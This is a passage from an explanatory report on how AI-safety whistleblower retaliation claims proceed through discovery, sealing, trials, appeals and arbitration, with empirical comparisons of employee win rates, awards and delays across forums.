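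Figure told CNBC that it fired Gruendel for poor performance and that his allegations were false, according to KMJournal. Gruendel says executives gave him a different reason, a vague change in business direction. Both reasons could be genuine, but juries tend to distrust an employer whose explanation changes. Kim also accuses Ba of changing explanations.

Gruendel also wants a jury, and his evidence would be easier to present to one than Kim's. Kalil reports in *'Skull-Cracking Force'* that Gruendel's complaint refers to the force that Figure's robot produced in tests. A lawyer can show jurors that number alongside the force that breaks a skull, and publishing it would not help anyone commit a crime. In Kim's case, jurors might need a biologist to explain the anthrax risk, and the judge might have to keep the most important exhibit from the public.

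Gruendel can also more easily identify a law that his employer might have broken. California employers must keep their workplaces safe, and that duty applies directly to a robot that could injure the staff testing it. No equally obvious law prohibits releasing a chatbot that can give users dangerous information about biology.

It is unclear how far Gruendel's case has progressed.

### Why most evidence stays private before trial

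Kim says he no longer has his work laptop or access to xAI's systems. He would have to get his own reports, Ba's messages and Grok's test results through discovery, the exchange of evidence between the two sides.

Outsiders see almost none of this material, because the parties send documents to each other, not to the judge. Depositions take place in lawyers' offices, and reporters have no right to attend. In *Seattle Times v. Rhinehart* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a judge with good reason can forbid a party to publish what it learned only through discovery. The Court reasoned that discovery forces people to hand over private information for use in a lawsuit, and that the public traditionally had no access to discovery.

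A judge usually does this by signing a protective order, which limits who may see material that the parties exchange before trial. The lawyers on both sides often draft the order together, and the judge signs it before seeing any of the documents it will cover. A typical order works like this:

1. Each side marks its own documents "confidential" or, for the most sensitive ones, "attorneys' eyes only".
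2. The other side may use confidential documents only for the lawsuit.
3. Documents for attorneys' eyes only go to the outside lawyers, their approved experts and the court. The worker usually cannot read them unless she wrote or received them.
4. If the other side challenges a marking, the party that chose it must justify it.
5. When the case ends, each side returns or destroys the other's documents.

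Suppose the hypothetical researcher sued under such an order. Her lawyers could show her the test report she wrote, but might not be able to show her the executives' emails about whether to release the model anyway. Yet she is probably the person best able to spot a false technical excuse in those emails. Her lawyers could hire an expert to read them, but many fired workers could not afford one.

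This arrangement is efficient. A large company might produce hundreds of thousands of documents, and a judge could not examine each one before the other side read it. Companies also hand over more when they know rivals will not see it. But marking a document confidential costs nothing, and the worker's lawyers have no reason to pay for a challenge unless they need to file that document. A company can therefore keep much harmless material private because nobody objects.

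A protective order can stop the researcher from sharing what she learns during the lawsuit, but not what she already knew, though her employment contract might restrict that. If the emails showed that the company had lied to California officials about a safety incident, she would normally need the company's consent or a judge's permission to send them to the attorney general. If a colleague brought a similar federal lawsuit, he could ask the judge to let him use the same documents. The Ninth Circuit favored such requests in *Foltz v. State Farm* (2003), partly because granting them avoids repeating the same discovery.

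The company can investigate the worker too. A plaintiff who seeks damages for emotional distress, as Kim does, may have to answer questions about his health and other causes of stress. The company can also ask for his messages to colleagues and evidence of his job search.

### How evidence reaches the public file

Much of this material first becomes public when a company asks for summary judgment, a ruling that no trial is necessary because the important facts are not in dispute. The company has to support its request with evidence. In California it must also file a numbered list of the facts it considers undisputed, citing evidence for each, and the worker must respond to every item. The list and the responses are often the quickest way for an outsider to understand a case.

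If xAI filed such a motion against Kim, it might attach his performance reviews and a statement from Ba. Kim's lawyers could respond with Ba's deposition, a statement from Hendrycks and any messages that showed Ba's reasons changing. All of this would go into the public file unless the judge sealed it. A company that files the motion to avoid a public trial may therefore have to disclose some of its evidence.

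A worker cannot make a company's document public just by attaching it to a motion. If the protective order covers the document, she files a version with the confidential parts blacked out and gives the judge the full text separately. In a California state court, the company has ten days to ask the judge to seal the full version, and if it doesn't, the document becomes public. The federal court in northern California gives the company seven days to justify sealing.

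### When a judge can seal a document

Kim's case will probably stay in state court, where California's rules on sealing apply. All his claims arise under state law, and he and xAI both count as California citizens, so xAI has no obvious ground for moving the case to federal court.

California's rules grew out of a lawsuit by the actress Sondra Locke against Clint Eastwood. The trial judge had excluded reporters from parts of the trial that took place without the jury. In *NBC Subsidiary v. Superior Court* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that the public has a First Amendment right to attend civil trials. Under the rules that followed, a judge can seal a document only after finding that:

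- an overriding interest outweighs the public's right to see it;
- that interest supports sealing the document;
- the interest would probably suffer if the document stayed open;
- the order seals no more than necessary;
- no less restrictive measure would work.

The parties' agreement to keep a document secret isn't enough on its own to seal it. The rules on sealing do not cover papers filed in disputes over discovery. If Kim's lawyers asked a judge to make xAI produce its biological-risk tests, the documents attached to that request would be much easier to keep secret than the same documents attached to a summary judgment motion.

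In federal courts in the western states, a party needs only "good cause" to seal papers connected with a minor procedural motion, but it needs "compelling reasons" if the motion is "more than tangentially related" to the merits. The Ninth Circuit drew that line in *Center for Auto Safety v. Chrysler* (2016), in which a safety group sought documents about an allegedly dangerous car part. The owners had asked for an order making Chrysler warn its customers, and the court held that sealing papers on such a request could require compelling reasons even though the request would not end the case.

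In *Kamakana v. Honolulu* (2006), the same court held that a party's embarrassment or fear of more lawsuits is not a compelling reason to seal a document. Protecting a trade secret can be a compelling reason. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others do not have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret.

An AI company would probably get its source code sealed under state or federal rules. It could also seal details of its computer security that would help someone steal a model. In the researcher's case, it could seal her virus prompts and the model's full answers, because publishing them might help someone make a weapon. That argument doesn't depend on trade secrets, and her own lawyers would have little reason to oppose it.

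The company would have more trouble sealing an email in which an executive wrote that it should release the model before a competitor did, whatever the tests showed. Such an email might be very embarrassing, but it contains no technical secret. The court might let the company black out a line or two about an unreleased product.

It is harder to predict whether a judge would seal test scores. Suppose the model had correctly answered 70 percent of a set of expert questions about viruses. The company could argue that a competitor would learn something from the score and that a criminal would learn which model to use. The researcher's lawyers could reply that the score contains no instructions, and that the company publishes the same kind of score for other models when the results are reassuring. A judge who required narrow sealing would probably keep the questions and answers secret but release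 the score.

Judges often depend on someone to argue for openness. The company wants secrecy, and the worker may not want to spend money fighting over documents that her lawyers can already read. News organizations can ask for access, as several did in *Overstock.com v. Goldman Sachs* (2014), and they won the release of some documents. But they first have to know that the case exists and that it contains something worth the legal bill.

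### What witnesses say in public

At trial, executives have to answer questions in front of the jury and anyone else in the courtroom. A judge can clear the room briefly to protect a secret. In *Waymo v. Uber*, a 2018 trial over self-driving car technology, the judge did so for some technical testimony and kept most of the trial open.

Kim and Hendrycks would probably be the main witnesses on one side and Ba on the other, and the jury would have to decide whom to believe. Hendrycks could be especially valuable to Kim because he was an adviser to xAI and heard part of the firing over the phone. But he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that made Kim its president shortly before the lawsuit. xAI's lawyers would certainly ask him about this connection, which the complaint does not mention.

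*Musk v. OpenAI*, which reached trial in spring 2026, was a much larger dispute between AI companies and executives, not a retaliation case. Musk, who helped found OpenAI, sued in 2024 over its move away from its original nonprofit structure. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Won't Shake Musk's Fraud Suit Ahead of Trial, Judge Says* (2026) reported that the judge said at a January hearing that a jury must decide whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised Musk that the company would not become for-profit.

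Some of the most revealing evidence came out before the trial began. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave a deposition in October 2025, which became public when lawyers filed it in court. He testified that he had written a 52-page memo for OpenAI's independent directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying. The directors fired Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. Court filings also quoted private notes from 2017 in which Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, worried about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company without Musk. Musk obtained the testimony and the notes only through the lawsuit, so he could not have included either in his first complaint.

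The memo has some bearing on safety, because a board that gets false answers from its chief executive cannot supervise him properly. But neither document explains how OpenAI tested a particular model or why it thought a release was safe.

Musk was the first witness at the trial. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he testified that AI had to be kept from people trying to make money from it, or it could end up "killing us all". He later acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, is for-profit, which he is unlikely to have volunteered in a complaint about OpenAI's profit motive. He then avoided elaborating because SpaceX, which had bought xAI, was in the quiet period before its stock market listing, when securities law restricts what a company can say.

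This testimony was about Musk's general views on AI risk and the motives of the people who build AI. Lawyers look for evidence that bears on the claims, and Musk's claims were about OpenAI's structure and its leaders' promises. A retaliation trial could bring out more about one safety decision. In Kim's case, his lawyers would want to ask Ba what he did after each warning, who else heard it, and whether anyone ran the biological tests Kim had proposed. xAI could object that the jury only has to decide why it fired Kim. A judge would probably allow some of these questions, because a manager's response to a warning can show whether he resented it, but probably wouldn't let the trial become a general inquiry into Grok.

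### The verdict and the appeal

A California civil jury has twelve members, and nine of them can decide the case. A federal jury must be unanimous unless the parties agree otherwise, so Gruendel would have to persuade every juror.

The jury normally answers the questions on a form. In Kim's case these would include whether he had reasonable cause to believe he was disclosing a violation of law, whether his disclosures contributed to the firing, and whether xAI had proved it would have fired him anyway. The jurors would answer each question yes or no without having to give reasons and, if he won, write the amount of his damages. A jury trial can therefore give the public more evidence than a Labor Department hearing but a less clear conclusion.

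An outsider may have to guess what a verdict means for safety. The jury that rejected Musk's claims against OpenAI in May 2026 was not asked whether AI was safe or OpenAI was careful. If Kim lost, the jury might have thought that Grok was harmless, that he had reported no violation of law, or that Ba had fired him for some other reason. The verdict form would rule out some of these explanations. Jurors are free to talk to reporters afterward, and sometimes do.

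Many California courts no longer provide a stenographer for civil trials, so the parties hire one, and an outsider may have to pay hundreds or thousands of dollars for a transcript. Anyone who waits too long to request the exhibits may find them gone, because the clerk can return them to the parties or destroy them once the case is over.

The loser can appeal. In a California court, the deadline is usually 60 days after the clerk or the other side gives notice of the judgment. The briefs become public, but sealed documents stay sealed unless the appeals court opens them. If the appeals court publishes its opinion, California trial judges must follow it.

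An appeal can settle a legal question before anyone has produced evidence. xAI could ask the judge to dismiss Kim's section 1102.5 claim on the ground that predicting an illegal act isn't disclosing one. If the judge dismissed the whole case for reasons like this and an appeals court reversed in a published opinion, other AI employees would know that the law can protect such a prediction.

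## Win rates, awards and delay compared

Too few AI safety retaliation claims have reached a decision to calculate a win rate. The best evidence comes from ordinary employment disputes, many of them about discrimination or pay. Employees who reach trial win more often, and win much more money, than employees who reach an arbitration hearing. Yet in a study of cases from 2019 and 2020, employees won 19 percent of the arbitrations that ended in a decision and only 1 percent of the federal lawsuits that did. Both findings can be true because most lawsuits end long before trial.

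### Arbitration hearings and trials

Outsiders learn little about any one arbitration from the disclosures California law requires, but researchers can use them to count cases. *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2011) used the American Arbitration Association's disclosures, which covered its cases nationwide, to study 3,945 employment arbitrations filed and finished between 2003 and 2007. All arose from agreements that employers had written for their workforces, not from contracts that executives had negotiated.

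About 59 percent of the cases settled. Arbitrators decided 1,213 after a hearing, and employees won 260 of those, or 21.4 percent. Colvin counted any award of damages, however small, as a win.

For comparison, Colvin used a 2003 study of court trials by Theodore Eisenberg and Elizabeth Hill. The Economic Policy Institute's *Comparison of outcomes of employment arbitration and litigation* puts both sets of figures into 2005 dollars:

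| | Arbitration | Federal court, discrimination cases | State court, cases not about civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee win rate, as a share of cases decided after a hearing or trial | 21.4% | 36.4% | 57% |
| Median damages when the employee won | $36,500 | $176,426 | $85,560 |
| Mean damages when the employee won | $109,858 | $394,223 | $575,453 |
| Mean damages, counting losses as zero | $23,548 | $143,497 | $328,008 |

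The bottom row is the win rate multiplied by the mean damages. In federal court, for example, 36.4 percent of $394,223 is about $143,500. By this measure, the average federal trial was worth six times as much to the employee as the average arbitration hearing, and the average state trial 14 times as much.

Most of the difference comes from the size of the damages. Employees won 1.7 times as often in federal trials as in arbitration, but the winners received 3.6 times as much. If arbitrators had found for employees as often as federal courts did, without changing the size of their awards, employees would still have received an average of only about $40,000 per hearing.

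The state court column is less reliable because it covers only 145 trials. The mean award is almost seven times the median, so a few huge verdicts must account for much of the total. The typical winner in state court received about half as much as the typical winner in federal court.

David Oppenheimer's 2003 study of California juries, which Colvin also cites, is a closer match for Devin Kim's wrongful discharge claim against xAI. Employees won 59 percent of 117 trials over common-law discharge claims, with median damages of $355,843 in 2005 dollars. Those trials took place in 1998 and 1999, so the amounts are a poor guide to what a jury would award an AI engineer now.

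*Empirical Research on Employment Arbitration* (Colvin, 2007) describes studies from the 1990s in which employees won 70 percent or more of decided arbitration cases. Many of those employees were executives with individually negotiated contracts, who often had a simple claim that the company had broken a written promise. A senior safety executive with such a contract may therefore have a better than 21.4 percent chance of winning, at least on the contract claim.

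### One hundred claims in each forum

A win rate at trial leaves out everyone whose case ended earlier. In *Comparative Analysis of Employment Arbitration and Employment Litigation* (2023), Katz, Kochan and colleagues tried to correct this by reading all the American Arbitration Association's employment awards from 2019 and 2020 and comparing them with federal employment cases from the same years. A grant from the National Academy of Arbitrators' research foundation supported the work.

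Employees won 31 percent of the arbitrations that reached a hearing and 40 percent of the lawsuits that reached trial, so court still looked better when only those cases were counted. But only 414 lawsuits reached trial. Judges ended another 14,240 by granting motions to dismiss or for summary judgment, and arbitrators ended 323 cases on motions. The employer won all of these cases. With them included, employees won 152 of 811 decided arbitrations (19 percent) and 164 of 14,654 decided lawsuits (1.1 percent).

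These percentages still leave out settlements, which ended 80 percent of the arbitrations and 72 percent of the lawsuits. If 100 employees filed claims in each forum and the same proportions held, the results would be:

| Result of 100 claims filed | Arbitration | Federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement | 80 | 72 |
| Employer wins on a motion | 8.0 | 27.2 |
| Employer wins after a hearing or trial | 8.3 | 0.5 |
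| Employee wins after a hearing or trial | 3.7 | 0.3 |

So few claims end in an employee win that settlement amounts matter more than anything else in the table. Neither the courts nor the American Arbitration Association records them. *Comparing Mandatory Arbitration and Litigation* (Colvin and Gough, 2014) offers the best available indication, from a survey of employees' lawyers. The lawyers reported that 43 percent of their federal settlements exceeded $100,000, compared with 38 percent in state court and 23 percent in arbitration.

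Applying those percentages to the 100 claims gives about 31 large settlements in federal court and 18 in arbitration. This is only an illustration, because it combines two studies of different years and different clients. But it shows how the choice of what to count can reverse the ranking:

| What counts as success | Arbitration | Federal court | Better for employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins, as a share of hearings or trials | 31% | 40% | Court |
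| Wins, as a share of all cases decided | 19% | 1% | Arbitration |
| Wins, as a share of cases filed | 3.7% | 0.3% | Arbitration |
| Wins and all settlements, as a share of cases filed | 84% | 72% | Arbitration |
| Wins and settlements above $100,000, as a share of cases filed | 22% | 31% | Court |

Katz and colleagues made a similar adjustment but compared rates with different denominators. They reasoned that employees who settle after a judge refuses summary judgment probably get reasonable money, and that such settlements make up 8 percent of lawsuits filed. Adding the 1 percent who win at trial gave 9 percent, which they concluded was still far below the rate in arbitration. But the arbitration rate was a share of cases decided. As a share of cases filed, the rates are about 8 percent in court and 4 percent in arbitration, before counting arbitration settlements that were also reasonable.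 Nobody knows how many of those there were, so the adjustment does not show that arbitration is better.

The 1 percent figure is also too low for the hypothetical researcher. Courts suspended most jury trials for much of 2020, but even twice as many trials would raise the rate only to about 2 percent. Federal judges also dismiss early many of the complaints filed by people without lawyers. Most importantly, the figure covers only federal courts, and her claims under California law would normally belong in a state court, as Kim's do.

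Outsiders can learn from a lawsuit even if it fails. All 100 federal complaints would be public, and about 21 of the cases would probably put evidence in the court's file. The employer would win 12 of those on summary judgment, 8 would settle after the judge denied summary judgment, and about 1 would go to trial. The 12 arbitration hearings would produce more decisions on the merits but normally no public evidence.

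### Whether the forums hear the same kinds of claims

Damages in arbitration may be low because smaller claims go there, rather than because arbitrators are stingy. A lawyer who works for a share of the winnings will not take a small claim to court, but might take it to arbitration, where the case costs less. Katz and colleagues found that 58 of the 152 employees who won in arbitration received less than $40,000, the minimum they assume a claim must be worth for a lawyer to sue. Some of those employees might have received nothing without arbitration.

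They also doubted their own figures on damages. In civil rights cases, the median was $39,000 in arbitration and $406,000 in court, although the federal discrimination statutes cap some kinds of damages at $300,000 or less. In wage cases, where the law leaves little discretion over the amount, the court median was still five times as high. They checked 25 arbitration awards in wage cases and found none that gave less than the law required. That suggests the employees who went to court had larger claims.

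Employees' win rates in arbitration hearings and trials were closer when Katz and colleagues compared claims under the same federal statutes. Employees won 36 percent of those hearings and 40 percent of those trials, a difference that could be due to chance.

In 2013, Colvin and Gough instead asked employees' lawyers about their most recent discrimination case decided in each forum, and 1,256 answered. The cases were similar. The median claim was $250,000 in arbitration and $227,500 in court, though the employees in arbitration were more likely to earn over $100,000.

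They still did worse in arbitration, where they won 46 percent of decided cases, compared with 62 percent in court. Median damages for the winners were $174,000 in arbitration and $225,000 in court, and mean damages were $362,390 and $676,688. Smaller claims therefore cannot explain the whole difference. They may explain a good part of it, because the median in court was only 1.3 times the median in arbitration, compared with almost five times in the older federal comparison.

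The survey mostly leaves out lawsuits that a judge threw out on a motion, because the lawyers described cases that had reached a verdict or an award. Colvin and Gough tried to deal with this by looking only at cases in which nobody had asked for summary judgment, and employees still won more often in court (68 percent) than in arbitration (46 percent). But that comparison still doesn't count the employees whose lawsuits were thrown out.

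Lawyers' screening also complicates the comparison. On average, the lawyers accepted 19 percent of potential clients with claims for court and 11 percent of those with claims for arbitration. If they were picking only the strongest arbitration cases, the lower win rate there is even more striking. They also said that an arbitration clause made them less willing to put time and money into a case, which could itself cause losses. An employee could then be worse off for having signed the agreement even if the arbitrator were fair. Employers that arbitrate repeatedly also do better than those that appear once, which may or may not reflect bias.

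Each study had a sponsor with an interest in its findings. The arbitrators' foundation paid for the study more favorable to arbitration, and an endowment of the American Association for Justice, the trial lawyers' group, paid for the survey. Their numbers are useful, but their conclusions about which forum is better for employees deserve some suspicion.

### Outcomes at the Labor Department

A SOX complaint rarely ends with OSHA finding for the worker. OSHA publishes the outcomes by fiscal year, which runs from October to September:

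| Outcome of SOX complaints at OSHA | 2022 | 2023 | 2018–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA finds retaliation (a "merit" finding) | 2 | 2 | 9 |
| Settled | 22 | 17 | 156 |
| Dismissed | 68 | 73 | 466 |
| Worker uses the kick-out right | 6 | 12 | 89 |
| Withdrawn | 7 | 10 | 83 |
| Total | 105 | 114 | 803 |

Over the six years, workers won 9 of the 475 complaints that OSHA either upheld or dismissed, or 1.9 percent. That was 1.1 percent of all 803 completed complaints. OSHA counts both settlements and merit findings as positive outcomes, which raises the figure to 21 percent.

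The pattern is similar across all the whistleblower laws OSHA enforces. In 2023, OSHA found merit in 23 of 3,649 cases, while 868 settled and workers withdrew 562. As of May 2026, 2023 was still the latest year on the agency's data page.

Merit findings alone understate OSHA's effectiveness because employers have good reason to settle when an investigator seems likely to rule against them, and some of the strongest complaints leave the agency through the kick-out right. Still, OSHA is mainly useful to a researcher as a place to negotiate and a necessary step toward a judge or jury.

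In the early years of SOX, workers did slightly better before the department's administrative law judges than before OSHA. *Unfulfilled Expectations*, Moberly's 2007 study, examined every SOX decision from the first three years of complaints. OSHA found for the worker in 13 of 361 decided cases (3.6 percent), and the judges did so in 6 of 93 (6.5 percent). Another 42 cases before the judges settled, and workers withdrew 92, about half of them to sue in federal court. Workers' success rate before the judges rises to 35.6 percent if settlements count as successes and withdrawals and cases sent to arbitration are excluded.

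The judges' office stopped compiling SOX outcomes in 2005, so anyone who wants a current win rate has to read the posted decisions and count the outcomes.

Moberly's findings on why workers lost are more useful to AI employees than the win rates. In 95 percent of the rulings for employers, the worker lost because they had missed a deadline or because the claim fell outside the statute in some other way. Few workers got as far as arguing about why the company had fired them. Those who did won more than half the time, but there can have been only a handful of them, since the judges found for six workers in all.

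SB 53 is about as new now as SOX was then. Its definitions of "covered employee" and "catastrophic risk" give employers similar grounds for a defense, and a judge or arbitrator who reads those definitions narrowly could dismiss many claims without deciding whether anyone retaliated.

SOX originally gave workers 90 days to complain, and a third of those who lost before a judge lost at least partly because they had missed that deadline. Congress later doubled the time to 180 days. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act's 90-day limit could cause many workers to lose for the same reason.

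Changing the deadline did not noticeably raise the win rate at OSHA. By June 2010, the Labor Department had upheld 25 SOX claims and dismissed 1,066, a win rate of 2.3 percent of cases decided (Center for Public Integrity, 2010). Employers' lawyers told the center that the complaints were weak or concerned ordinary workplace disagreements. Moberly (2012), in *Sarbanes-Oxley's Whistleblower Provisions*, instead blamed officials and judges who had undermined the statute. The win rate cannot show which explanation is right, because either would produce a low rate.

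### Verdicts that did not last

The trial studies report the damages courts awarded, not what employees finally collected. Employers often appeal large verdicts, and Katz and colleagues list how often appeals succeed as one of the subjects that still need research.

Trevor Murray, a bond strategist, said UBS fired him in 2012 for refusing to slant his research in favor of the bank's products. At a trial in 2017, he asked for at least $3 million. The jury awarded him $903,300, according to American Banker's *UBS ordered to pay $903,000 for firing mortgage market analyst*. The trial judge, Katherine Polk Failla, then told both sides to try to settle because appeals and a possible retrial could take a long time.

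The court proceedings in Murray's case took more than eight years. Claims Journal (2022) reported that the federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict in 2022 over the jury instructions on retaliatory intent. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2024, but its ruling didn't restore Murray's award.

In February 2025, the appeals court threw out the verdict again, by 2 to 1, over a different part of the jury instructions. Failla had told jurors that Murray's whistleblowing contributed to the firing if it "tended to affect in any way" the bank's decision. The majority held that the whistleblowing had to have helped cause the decision. According to Insurance Journal (2025), the ruling also cancelled an award of $1.77 million for Murray's legal bills, almost twice the damages.

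The U.S. Supreme Court declined to take the case again in November 2025. Jarvis (2026) reports in *UBS Whistleblower To Get Full Retrial On Long-Running Case* that Failla's court ordered a full retrial in February 2026. The two sides settled the next month, according to Bloomberg Law's *UBS Settles With Ex-Strategist Who Claimed to Be Whistleblower* (2026).

Arbitration decisions are hard to overturn, whether the worker wins or loses, so Murray would very probably have kept the money if an arbitrator had made the same mistake about causation.

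Sanford Wadler, former general counsel of the California laboratory equipment company Bio-Rad, kept most of his jury award on appeal. He said the company had fired him for reporting possible bribery in China. In *Wadler v. Bio-Rad Laboratories* (2019), the Ninth Circuit threw out the extra money he had won under Dodd-Frank, as well as the SOX verdict, which rested on a faulty jury instruction. It left in place almost $8 million, including $5 million in punitive damages, because the jury had also found for him on a California wrongful discharge claim. Under OpenAI's terms, an arbitrator would hear a wrongful discharge claim like his, leaving only the SOX claim for a jury.

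### Time to a decision

Arbitration takes about half as long as a lawsuit that goes to trial:

| | Arbitration | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Cases from 2003 to 2007 (Colvin) and earlier trials (Eisenberg and Hill), mean time to a decision or trial | 361.5 days | 709 days (federal), 723 days (state) |
| Cases from 2019 and 2020 (Katz and colleagues), median for cases heard or tried | 14.8 months | 31 months (federal) |
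| The same study, median for cases that settled | 9.7 months | 12 months (federal) |

Most claims settle, and arbitration saved only a little over two months in those cases. It saves more time in the minority of cases that need a decision, and the difference grows if the loser in court appeals.

Lawyers in Colvin and Gough's survey had a less favorable view of arbitration's speed than these figures would suggest. Thirty-eight percent said an arbitration clause had a negative effect on the speed of a case, and 33 percent said it had a positive one. Several said they had learned of the clause only after suing, when the employer asked the judge to send the case to arbitration. The researcher would face a similar delay if she sued first to get her allegations into the public record.

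OSHA's yearly tables don't show how long complaints take. They show that over six years workers took 89 SOX complaints to federal court under the kick-out right, which requires a wait of at least 180 days. Investigations could slow during a reorganization that the Labor Department has proposed for fiscal 2027. JD Supra reports that OSHA would keep 76 employees, about two-thirds of its whistleblower staff, to handle claims under the main workplace safety law. SOX complaints would apparently move to another office.

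### Researchers with large equity stakes

An AI researcher who loses unvested stock worth millions has little in common with the typical employee in these studies. Among the arbitrations in Colvin's data with a known salary, 82.4 percent involved someone who earned less than $100,000, and only 57 people earned more than $250,000. Only 14 of those 57 got a decision, so their results are an uncertain guide. Six of the 14 won (42.9 percent), compared with 22.7 percent of employees who earned less than $100,000. Average damages, counting losses as zero, were $165,671 for the higher earners and $19,069 for the lower earners.

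Colvin and Gough's survey found no such advantage. Employees who earned more than $100,000 won slightly less often than others in both forums. The survey is still the best source for the researcher, because it separates out these employees and also those who alleged retaliation, though the retaliation was for complaints about discrimination:

| Cases that reached a decision | Arbitration | Court |
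|---|---|---|
| Win rate, retaliation claims | 45% | 67% |
| Median damages when the employee won, retaliation claims | $175,000 | $330,000 |
| Win rate, employees earning over $100,000 | 43% | 58% |
| Median damages when the employee won, employees earning over $100,000 | $394,500 | $675,000 |
| Mean share of the claimed amount, for winners earning over $100,000 | 59% | 78% |

Suppose the researcher claims $3 million, most of it for stock that would have vested if the company had not fired her. At the last two win rates and shares for high earners, a claim that reached a decision would be worth about $760,000 on average in arbitration (43 percent of 59 percent of $3 million) and $1.36 million in court. These are crude estimates from a few dozen arbitrations, and probably no employee in the survey had a claim quite like hers.

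If an arbitration were certain to reach a hearing, court would be worth more only if the employee's lawsuit had at least a 56 percent chance of reaching trial. An ordinary retaliation claim with good documents might have that chance. A claim that depends on an untested definition in SB 53 might not, and Attaullah Baig's first complaint against Meta failed before trial. An arbitration can also end before a hearing. Lawyers in the survey reported a motion for summary judgment in 48 percent of their arbitrations, and OpenAI's terms allow such motions.

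Two of the usual arguments for arbitration have less force for her. She doesn't need a cheap forum to attract a lawyer, because the lawyers in the survey wanted a claim worth at least $58,000 on average, and hers is worth 50 times that. She may also be able to afford a delay if she sold some vested stock before she left. But an engineer who can't yet sell her shares in a private company could be wealthy but short of cash, and unable to wait two and a half years for a trial.

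Valuing her stock is a problem that most of the employees in these studies did not have. Whoever decides her case must determine what shares in a private lab were worth, on which date, and whether she would have stayed long enough to receive them. If the company's value doubled between the firing and the hearing, the choice of date could affect her award more than any difference between the forums in the table.

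## Do employers who arbitrate often have an advantage?

Several studies of American Arbitration Association cases have found that employees are less likely to win against employers that arbitrate often, but the studies differ on the reason. Arbitrators may favor companies that could hire them again, or large companies may have better lawyers and face weaker claims. No study measures the effect for AI companies.

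A repeat employer, meaning one that appears in more than one arbitration in the data, may do better than an employer that appears only once. Separately, an employer may do better in a repeat pairing, where it appears before the same arbitrator more than once. An advantage in repeat pairings is more suspicious, because a company's money and lawyers should help it about equally before any arbitrator.

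### From the courts to arbitration

In 1974 the legal scholar Marc Galanter divided people who use the courts into "repeat players", such as insurance companies, and "one shotters", such as accident victims. *Empirically Investigating the Source of the Repeat Player Effect in Consumer Arbitration* (Chandrasekher and Horton, 2019) summarizes his argument that repeat players have better information, easier access to specialists, and chances to build relationships with the people who run the system. Galanter was writing about courts, where the two sides normally have no say in which judge they get, whereas in arbitration a company also helps to choose the person who decides the case.

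Lisa Blomgren Amsler, then publishing as Lisa Bingham, brought the idea to employment arbitration. *Employment Arbitration* (Amsler, 1997) examined 270 awards from 1993 and 1994, and her studies from that decade found that employees did worse against repeat employers. In 1998 she reported a similar result for repeat pairings. *Privatized Justice* (Wintman, 2021), a bachelor's thesis that reviews this research and adds a large study of its own, reports that critics objected that her sample was small and selective.

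### How much less often employees win

Colvin had enough cases to examine both claims. About two-thirds of the arbitrations from 2003 to 2007 involved a repeat employer, and the cases that reached an award ended like this:

| | Employee win rate, as a share of cases decided | Mean damages, counting losses as zero |
|---|---|---|
| Employer appears once in the data | 31.6% | $40,546 |
| Repeat employer, no repeat pairing | 18.6% | $19,146 |
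| Repeat employer, repeat pairing | 12.0% | $7,451 |

The gap between the last two rows is based on few cases. Employees won about 26 of the 216 awards in repeat pairings, and would have won about 40 at the rate in the row above. The difference in win rates is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in damages could be.

Colvin then estimated each effect while controlling for the other, the year, and whether the employee had a lawyer. Facing a repeat employer cut the odds of an employee win by 49 percent, and a repeat pairing cut them by a further 40 percent. Odds are wins divided by losses, so the win rate falls by smaller percentages. An employee with a 31.6 percent chance of winning against a one-time employer would have about a 19 percent chance against a repeat employer, and 12 percent in a repeat pairing.

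These are almost the same as the raw figures, so the controls explain very little of the gap. But the controls don't include the employer's size, the type of claim or the strength of the evidence, none of which appears in the disclosures Colvin used.

Colvin and Gough found both effects again in 2,802 awards over 11 years (*Individual Employment Rights Arbitration in the United States*, 2015). They counted each employer's cases instead of dividing employers into two groups. According to Chandrasekher and Horton, each additional case lowered the odds of an employee win by 0.3 percent. If one employer has 100 more cases than another, the odds of an employee win against it are about 26 percent lower, enough to reduce a 19 percent chance of winning to 15 percent.

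Employers may have an advantage only if they are among those that arbitrate most often. Horton and Chandrasekher studied 5,883 employment cases filed between July 2009 and December 2013. Employees were less likely to win against employers in the top two groups by number of cases, according to the abstract in Disputing's *Employment Arbitration After the Revolution*. Against employers with fewer cases, employees did no worse than against those with only one.

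Wintman's results agree with Colvin's on repeat employers but not on repeat pairings. Among 13,245 cases that employees filed between 2012 and 2018, arbitrators decided 1,303 after a hearing. Employees won 20 percent of the decided cases against repeat employers and 29.5 percent of those against other employers. But Wintman found no sign that repeat pairings hurt employees, and in one model employees did slightly better in such pairings.

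It is hard to say who is right about repeat pairings. Wintman's cases are more recent, but between a quarter and a third of all the records lacked the arbitrator's name, which would hide some repeat pairings. Arbitrators also dismissed 18 percent of the cases before a hearing. Wintman's totals imply a dismissal rate of about 20 percent for repeat employers and 7 percent for the others, so comparing only hearings misses part of repeat employers' advantage. Yet once Wintman allowed for how often the employer arbitrated, dismissals were less common in repeat pairings.

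### Five explanations and how to test them

Different explanations for the advantage would leave different evidence:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Arbitrators want more work from the employer | The same arbitrator is kinder to employers likely to return than to other employers in similar cases |
| The employer knows arbitrators' records | The employer removes unfavorable names from lists of candidates more accurately than employees do |
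| The employer has better lawyers | The employer also does better in court, and its advantage shrinks among cases handled by the same law firm |
| The employer settles strong claims early | The claims it settles are stronger than the ones it fights, by a wider margin than at other employers |
| The employer treats its staff more fairly | Independent reviewers find fewer strong claims among all the complaints against it, including those that never reach an arbitrator |

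Researchers have tested early settlement more directly than any other explanation for the advantage, and the results don't favor it. Colvin and Gough found no link between settlement and how often an employer arbitrated. Wintman found that repeat employers settled about 64 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for other employers. If repeat employers were quietly paying off everyone with a good claim, one would expect them to settle more often.

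The explanation could still be right, because neither study had data on claims that ended before anyone filed them. A large employer with a good internal complaints process might resolve its worst mistakes there, and an employer with terms like OpenAI's might settle other disputes during the cooling-off period.

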